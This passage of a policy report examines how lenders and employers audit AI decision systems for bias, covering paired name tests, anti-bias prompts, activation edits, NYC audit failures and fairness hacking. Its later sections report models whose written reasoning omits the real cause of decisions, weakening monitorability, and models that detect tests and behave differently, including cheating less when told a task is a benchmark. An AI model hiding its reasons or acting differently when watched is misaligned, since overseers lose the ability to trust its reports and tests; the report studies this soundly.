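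Changes after release are also harder to control. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy note that new instructions or reference documents can change a system's behaviour without clearly counting as one. In one of their case studies, a firm rebuilt its document collection every week. Over six weeks, the share of made-up answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody reassessed the system. A new version of the base model could change behaviour far more. The lender can usually keep using the old version for a while, but once the maker retires it, all the test results on file are for a model the lender no longer uses.

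### Changing only the name

The main bias test for language models predates them. Researchers send out pairs of applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and count how often the two get different answers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with human employers in Boston and Chicago, and found that CVs with typically White names received 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

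Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models, with about 6,000 real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates per model. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Most pairs get the same answer twice, so only the others affect the result:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test is used to check whether chance could explain the gap. Its statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), is 186 here, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

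None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3 points even after a correction for testing many models. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. The results by sex also changed direction, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and ten of the 12 newer models tested favouring women. The claim that bias reversed between generations relies on a single 2023 model, and Gao and colleagues did not test what caused the change. But the study shows that a provider can't assume a new version will be biased by the same amount, or even in the same direction, as the old one. A gap in favour of a minority is not a defence, because EU law protects Black and White candidates alike from less favourable treatment on grounds of ethnic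 origin.

The lender could run paired tests without using repayment records, making risky loans or knowing any real applicant's ethnic origin. Paired tests are also precise. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error for GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.3 points, compared with 2.8 points for the gap in true positive rates in the lender's trial of 2,000 people.

But the test measures only the effect of the signal that changes. The lender's old scoring model did not use names, so it would pass, even though its impact ratio was 0.72. Job tenure produced that gap, and a paired test gives both applicants the same tenure. The test is therefore better evidence about direct than indirect discrimination, and a lender that reported only paired tests would leave out the disparity that was its original problem.

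### When anti-bias instructions stop working

An obvious way to prevent bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. In a simple paired test with real CVs from information technology, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates close to zero.

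The researchers then kept the instructions against bias but added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. (The maker of an open-weight model publishes its internal numbers, so anyone can run or alter it.) Across all the tests, racial and gender gaps reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

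Small changes had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Removing names did not solve the problem, because some models also favoured candidates who mentioned a historically Black college.

An intervention inside the model did better. A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that tracks race. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model then processed a CV, they adjusted each list of activations v so that it sat exactly at the midpoint:

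v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If texts about one group average 4 along the direction and texts about the other average 2, the value becomes 3 for every candidate, and the rest of the list stays the same. The researchers applied this at every layer of the model, with a similar direction for gender.

The edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always kept them below 2.5. It also worked for the college signal, although the researchers had used invented people in a different kind of text to find the directions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Since invented people were enough to find the directions, a lender could probably build such an edit without collecting data on anyone's ethnic origin.

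But the edit requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most leading commercial models don't allow. A lender might have to choose between a stronger model that it can only instruct and a weaker one that it can edit. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its scenarios mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so even these tests were simpler than real hiring.

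### Newer models and the design of the audit

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less bias when they audited five recent models. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit and emergency patients. The models rated one person at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, and the interval around it included zero.

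This result shows that recent models mostly pass the simple version of the test, which earlier models also passed when given an anti-bias instruction. It does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts were minimal and included no company culture or strict quota.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their audit could have missed by planting artificial disparities in some rankings. Their analysis reliably detected the large disparities but not the small ones. They could rule out a penalty in hiring rankings as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending rankings.

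The researchers also found that the design of an audit can create a disparity. When they reworded the instructions, Black-named applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on the five-point rating scale, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. In the rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by about 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured, so an employer that ranks candidates this way should shuffle the order and average the results.

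### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Robustness tests for language models often use a fixed set of attacks and report the share that the system withstands. Such tests can reveal a careless design, but safeguards that pass them often fail against attackers who adapt to the safeguards, as early defences for image classifiers did.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the AI Security Institute's human testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. However, the time they needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

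### Turning the Act into benchmarks

COMPL-AI, which Philipp Guldimann and colleagues published in 2024, translated the Act's general requirements into technical ones and matched them with existing benchmarks for language models. The researchers tested 12 well-known models and found weaknesses in the models' robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as shortcomings in the benchmarks. A test suite like this can help a lender compare base models before buying one, but it can't show whether the lender's finished system meets Article 15, because it doesn't test the instructions, documents and software around the model.

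Paul and Nandy's framework tests the finished system with 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically before each release and during use. Each result includes the number of the article it relates to. Paul and Nandy also describe seven gaps that appear when engineers apply the Act's technical articles to systems that generate text. Three of these gaps are that the same input can give different outputs, that nobody can define accuracy for an open-ended answer as they can for a yes-or-no decision, and that software may act faster than a person can intervene.

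For robustness, they replace the Act's "appropriate" level with a formula:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

Suppose a lender's documentation claims that the system withstands 95% of test attacks, the lender tolerates a drop of three points, and the published state of the art gives a floor of 90%. The pass mark is then 92%. The lender has to record where each number came from so that an authority can dispute the numbers. But a lender that claimed only 91% would get a pass mark of 90%, so a lender can lower its pass mark by claiming less.

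Bias in free text needs a different measure, because answers can be correct and still discourage one group more than another. Paul and Nandy measure eight features of each answer, including how cautious it is, how strongly it recommends something and how many numbers it gives. They then change the implied age, income, region or gender of the person asking and test whether any feature shifts. Three of the eight features shifted in a chatbot that gave financial advice.

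The framework found all eight problems that human experts had found in that chatbot, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. It also found all four in a system that wrote marketing texts. These results are encouraging but limited, because the comparison can't reveal problems that both the framework and the experts missed. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they tested only two systems, that they judged failures by their own reading of the Act, and that the eight features will miss other kinds of bias. They also warn that a passing result covers only the criteria written into the checks.

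### Does the written reasoning name the real reason?

Language models can write a clear paragraph explaining any decision, and the lender might be tempted to send that paragraph to the applicant, but it may not report what influenced the decision. Researchers can test this by changing one input, finding the cases in which the decision changes, and checking whether the paragraph mentions that input.

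Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet writes out before answering. In a setting where the model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points, it reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the race or gender signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. With a sample this small, the true rate of such mentions could be as high as about 5%, but anyone relying on the reasoning to detect bias would still have missed almost all of it.

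Earlier tests had similar results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotype-based answers without mentioning the stereotype (described in Veldanda, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, 2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

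The evidence on current models is less direct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one model is now commonly used to check another by reading its actions and reasoning, so AISI has a strong interest in whether that reasoning is informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

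One reason is that newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A loan decision is much easier than such a problem, so a current model could probably make one without writing down any of the considerations behind it. These results don't measure how often current models leave the real reason out of an explanation, but they give a lender no reason to trust such an explanation more than in 2025.

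The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", and a paragraph that leaves out what changed the decision would not do so. The lender can instead change the application and run the system again, as it could with its old model, but it needs several runs because the answers can vary. If an income of €2,500 gets an approval in 19 runs out of 20, the lender has evidence for telling the applicant that a higher income would have helped.

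Explanations may also differ in quality between groups. Veldanda gave five models 80 scenarios with a fixed decision and asked them to explain the decision, changing only the person's name or other group signal. All eight measures of the explanations, such as length, tone and reading level, showed "significant" disparities. But the test counted the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Any two texts differ in length, so ordinary variation in wording would also count as a disparity. The difference between two explanations for the same person would have been a better baseline.

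Only four of the 25 results that take direction into account were significant, and none of those four concerned race. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men did. Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, although that result came from only eight scenarios. A lender that uses a language model to write its refusal letters has reason to run this kind of test on them, with the better baseline.

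### When the model recognises the test

A provider's test is useful to an authority only if the system behaves the same way with real applicants. With the lender's old scoring model, this depended mainly on whether the test data resembled later applications, because the model could not behave differently in a test unless someone had built it to. A language model may behave differently without anyone intending it, because it can often detect from the text that it is being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result, and describes this as a key problem for evaluations of models in general.

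Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Bias tests are especially easy to recognise, because there are few other plausible reasons to send a model four identical CVs with different names. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about what such a request had been for, the models named a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The figure was 2% when the candidates also differed in quality.

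Suppose a lender's model favours one group by ten percentage points in real use but treats both groups equally whenever it detects a test. If it detects 96% of the test cases, the lender will measure a gap of 0.4 points.

It is less clear whether models change their behaviour this much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped some choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. In another post there, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version,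 the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single, rather artificial task.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. This complicates bias audits, because a standard paired test makes its purpose obvious.

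The lender can reduce the problem by testing in conditions that closely match ordinary use. It could take applications it has just processed, change the name on each, and send them through the live system one at a time in the usual format, comparing the new answers with the original ones but not acting on them. Each altered application would look like any other, and the live system would also include the company details and quotas that interfere with the anti-bias instructions. An authority could ask for this comparison alongside the provider's laboratory results, and a large difference between the two would be a reason to doubt the laboratory results.

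## What have mandatory bias audits produced, and how easily can the evidence be shaped?

The lender would run most of the tests described so far on its own model. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, instead requires independent bias audits of the tools employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial algorithms. An employer must have its tool audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

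### What an audit must contain

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The median is an odd choice because employers set their own cut-offs, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 520 from the first and 480 from the second score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 130 from the first group and 70 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, which the audit does not have to report.

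An audit also need not cover age or disability, and the auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratios exclude people whose race or sex is unknown, although the audit must report how many there are. The data can be pooled from several employers. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define as any data that are not historical. The required figures don't compare the tool's choices with how well people would have done the job, so an audit cannot detect the kind of gap that the equal opportunity metric measures.

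No audit result violates Local Law 144, so an employer with an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about a bad result. Discrimination law, which other agencies enforce, still applies to the hiring decision.

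### Why nobody can count the missing audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would. They found audit reports for 18 of 391 employers and notices for 13. These figures don't establish that the other employers without audit reports, some 95% of the total, were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

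An employer without a posted audit may therefore have no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool is out of scope. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it hasn't published, on legal advice, or one on its website that the students missed. An employer without a posted notice may have emailed it to candidates. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

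Employers' discretion to decide whether their tools are in scope probably also skews which audits are published. An employer that ignores the law could be fined at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could support a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers with bad results therefore have the most reason to decide that their tools are out of scope. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

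### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the reports that Wright and colleagues collected had about 30 ratios each, 96% of them above 0.8, which leaves roughly one low ratio per report. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the groups defined by race and sex together can be small.

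The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem than the ratios. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but some pooled it across employers. Several employers using the same vendor's tools posted reports with many identical figures, and readers could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Among the 16% of reports that used test data, one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function instead of the tool, so the test would show hardly any bias however biased the tool was.

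Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several of them for more applicants than it was known. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if all x people with missing data belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose the lender's trial had included another 300 applicants of unknown ethnic origin. If they all belonged to group B, its approval rate could be anywhere from 550 ÷ 1,300, or 42%, if none were approved, to 850 ÷ 1,300, or 65%, if all were. With group A's rate still at 76%, the impact ratio would be between 0.56 and 0.86. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing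 people were distributed like the others.

They recommend that auditors also report the selection rate among people with missing data, which takes almost no extra work. If the lender knew it had approved 200 of the 300 people with missing data, the range would shrink to between 0.66 and 0.82.

Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions from such data. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

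### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the field. The main practical difficulty in the audits was getting data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the records and could cite trade secrets or confidentiality agreements to withhold them. One auditor said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

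Other practices could affect the results without anyone acting in bad faith. Auditors guessed race and sex from names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is evenly split. Some clients released little data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. That is understandable, but a client that looks for errors only after a bad result will mostly correct the errors that made it look bad.

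The interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. Some employers had another department do the audit and called that independent. Some auditors sold advice to the companies they audited, which American law restricts for financial auditors. Others thought that working closely with a client improved its data and therefore the audit. That view has some merit, but an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason to keep the client happy.

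### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

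Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 17 concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison covers only companies that had at least tried to comply.

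DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that DCWP had not consistently used the technical help available from another city office.

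Enforcement may now become tougher. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the commissioner wanted to emphasise enforcing existing laws on AI, but no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public so far. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit duty.

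### Shaping the evidence without lying

A company can mislead an authority with true figures by choosing which ones to report after seeing the results. The lender could do this in many ways with its model.

| What the lender chooses | Result it leaves out | Result it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio of 0.72 | True positive rates of 90% in both groups |
| Test data | Impact ratio of 0.72 among all applicants | Impact ratio of 1.00 among applicants with over two years in their job |
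| Grouping | True positive rate of 82% for women in group B | True positive rate of 90% for group B as a whole |
| Threshold | Impact ratio of 0.72 at a score of 70 | Impact ratio of 0.75 at a score of 65 |
| Model version | Impact ratio of 0.72 for the model in use | Impact ratio of 0.80 for a version with rent records, still in testing |

The threshold row assumes that 810 people in group A and 608 in group B score at least 65. The other figures come from earlier examples. A lender could defend several of these choices, for instance by arguing that equal opportunity is the right metric for credit. But an authority that sees only the right-hand column can't tell whether the lender chose a metric for that reason or because it gave the best number.

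A lender can also exploit chance variation by choosing which month to audit. Suppose 200 people from each group apply every month, and the model's true approval rates stay at 76% and 55%. The impact ratio then has about a 9% chance of reaching 0.8 in any one month, and a two-in-three chance of reaching it in at least one month of a year. The lender could therefore probably report a passing ratio for "a recent month", although the ratio for the whole year would almost certainly fail.

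A developer that trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap can also benefit from luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this *D-Hacking* (discrimination-hacking), after p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats analyses until one is statistically significant. According to a project description from DSI Scholars (2022), such a search can even increase unfairness on new data.

Lenders also use the search to find less discriminatory alternatives, so banning it would be a mistake. But if the chosen model had an impact ratio of 0.80 in the search and 0.74 on new applicants, the lender should report 0.74.

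*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways of making a model look fair. The first is to keep one metric while adding or dropping sensitive characteristics, and the second is to search for a favourable metric. Remedies for p-hacking work reasonably well against the first, but remedies for the second are still immature. The paper's most famous example is the COMPAS developer's reply to ProPublica. Calling that reply fairness hacking seems harsh, because the developer relied on a recognised metric, but the example shows how hard it is to separate hacking from reasonable disagreement about metrics.

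### What an auditor can tell from outputs

How much of this an outside auditor could detect depends on what the lender hands over.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A table of decisions | Rates and ratios for the people in the table | Whether anyone is missing from it, and which model decided |
| The ability to run the model | How decisions change when inputs change | Whether this is the model in use, and what else the lender tried |
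| Development records, internals and live logs as well | Which versions and tests the lender discarded, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Anything the lender never recorded |

Most of the New York calculations require only a table of decisions, and the law does not entitle auditors to more. An auditor with such a table can check the arithmetic but little else. An auditor who can run the model can also do paired tests and search for loopholes, but even unlimited runs don't show whether the lender could have built a fairer model.

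Vendors resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear losing trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues point to a compromise that Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which auditors run any test they like on the system's internals through a remote connection, without seeing the model's parameters. The vendor has to spend engineering time on this, and the auditors need the skills to use it.

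### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the lender to record the metric, groups, test period, threshold and pass mark before seeing any results, much as the draft European bias standard requires for metrics and tolerances. This prevents the lender from picking a month when the results happened to be good, but a lender that has already run the tests privately can still record the choices it knows will pass. Setting the tests in advance also makes honest corrections harder. If the lender notices halfway through that it forgot to test for age, it should be able to add the test, as long as it discloses the change.

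Another option is to report the results for every reasonable combination of choices, which is called multiverse analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) uses it to guard against fairness hacking. With three metrics, three groupings, two data sets and two thresholds, the lender would report 36 results. It could no longer hide the 0.72, but somebody would still have to decide which choices are reasonable, and the authority would have to decide which of the 36 results matter.

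Independent test data would stop the lender from choosing which records it is tested on, but collecting such data for lending costs money. The lender's trial caused €280,000 in extra defaults, and an authority that wanted its own data would face similar costs for each market it covers. Data from another lender would be cheaper, but that lender's applicants might not resemble this one's.

Publication lets outsiders find problems that the authority missed, as the researchers did in New York. Gerchick and colleagues want a public register, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits, as some employers had done. They also want employers to register an audit before using a tool. But publication also gives companies an incentive to avoid finding problems. Protecting published results from use in court would reduce that incentive, but it would also take evidence away from people who have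 suffered discrimination.

According to Cunningham and Witt, Connecticut's 2026 law requires employers to give notices about hiring tools but not to audit them for bias, and it lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, but it will also reward selective testing unless courts ask which tests the employer left out.

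Changing how auditors are chosen and paid would also help. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can shop around for a lenient one. An authority could instead assign auditors and charge companies a fee. This would require enough qualified auditors, and those in New York had not yet agreed on how to define an auditor.

### Lessons for the AI Act's self-assessment

Under the AI Act, the lender would assess itself, whereas Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor. The lender would also have to conclude that its model meets the Act's requirements, while a New York employer only has to publish numbers. The Act covers many more kinds of harm, but the lender's test results go into a file that the public cannot see.

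Some of New York's weaknesses could still recur in Europe. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system on the Annex III list conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The lender can't use this exception, because it does not apply to systems that profile people, but makers of other tools will be tempted to say their tools play only a minor role. The provider also sets its own pass marks, so it can shape the evidence in every way listed in the table above. Outsiders found many of the faults in New York's audits because those audits were public. In Europe only an authority could find such faults, and the Comptroller's review shows that an authority can miss many of them even when it has the documents.

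The case for self-assessment is nevertheless good. The provider knows its system best and already has the data that auditors in New York struggled to get. It can test every new version, whereas an auditor who comes once a year sees only one. Requiring outside assessors for every listed use would be expensive, especially for small firms, and there may not be enough competent assessors. Self-assessment also keeps responsibility with the provider, which cannot point to an auditor's certificate when something goes wrong. New York's experience supports part of this argument, since requiring an independent auditor did not prevent audits based on random numbers.

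However, Groves and colleagues cite research finding that independent third parties tend to produce better audits than internal teams do. The New York audits may have been poor because the law required so little and nobody checked them, not because outsiders did them. A provider that assesses itself has at least as strong a motive as an outside auditor to choose tests that make its system look good, and it does not have to show anyone else the results before the system goes into use.

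Self-assessment therefore depends heavily on what authorities do afterwards, and the Act gives them better tools than New York's auditors had. Under Article 74 they can obtain the documentation, the training and test data, and in some cases the source code. Article 99 provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for answering an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If an authority asked for all the lender's bias tests and the lender sent only the ones it had passed, the reply would be incomplete.

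An authority could also choose the test period, which would prevent the lender from reporting its luckiest month. With 200 applicants a month from each group, the authority would need about five months to match the size of the original trial. It would have to notify the lender beforehand, because the lender cannot keep ethnic data indefinitely and would have to ask new applicants for it. The lender might then behave better during those months, but a change to the model would appear in its version records.
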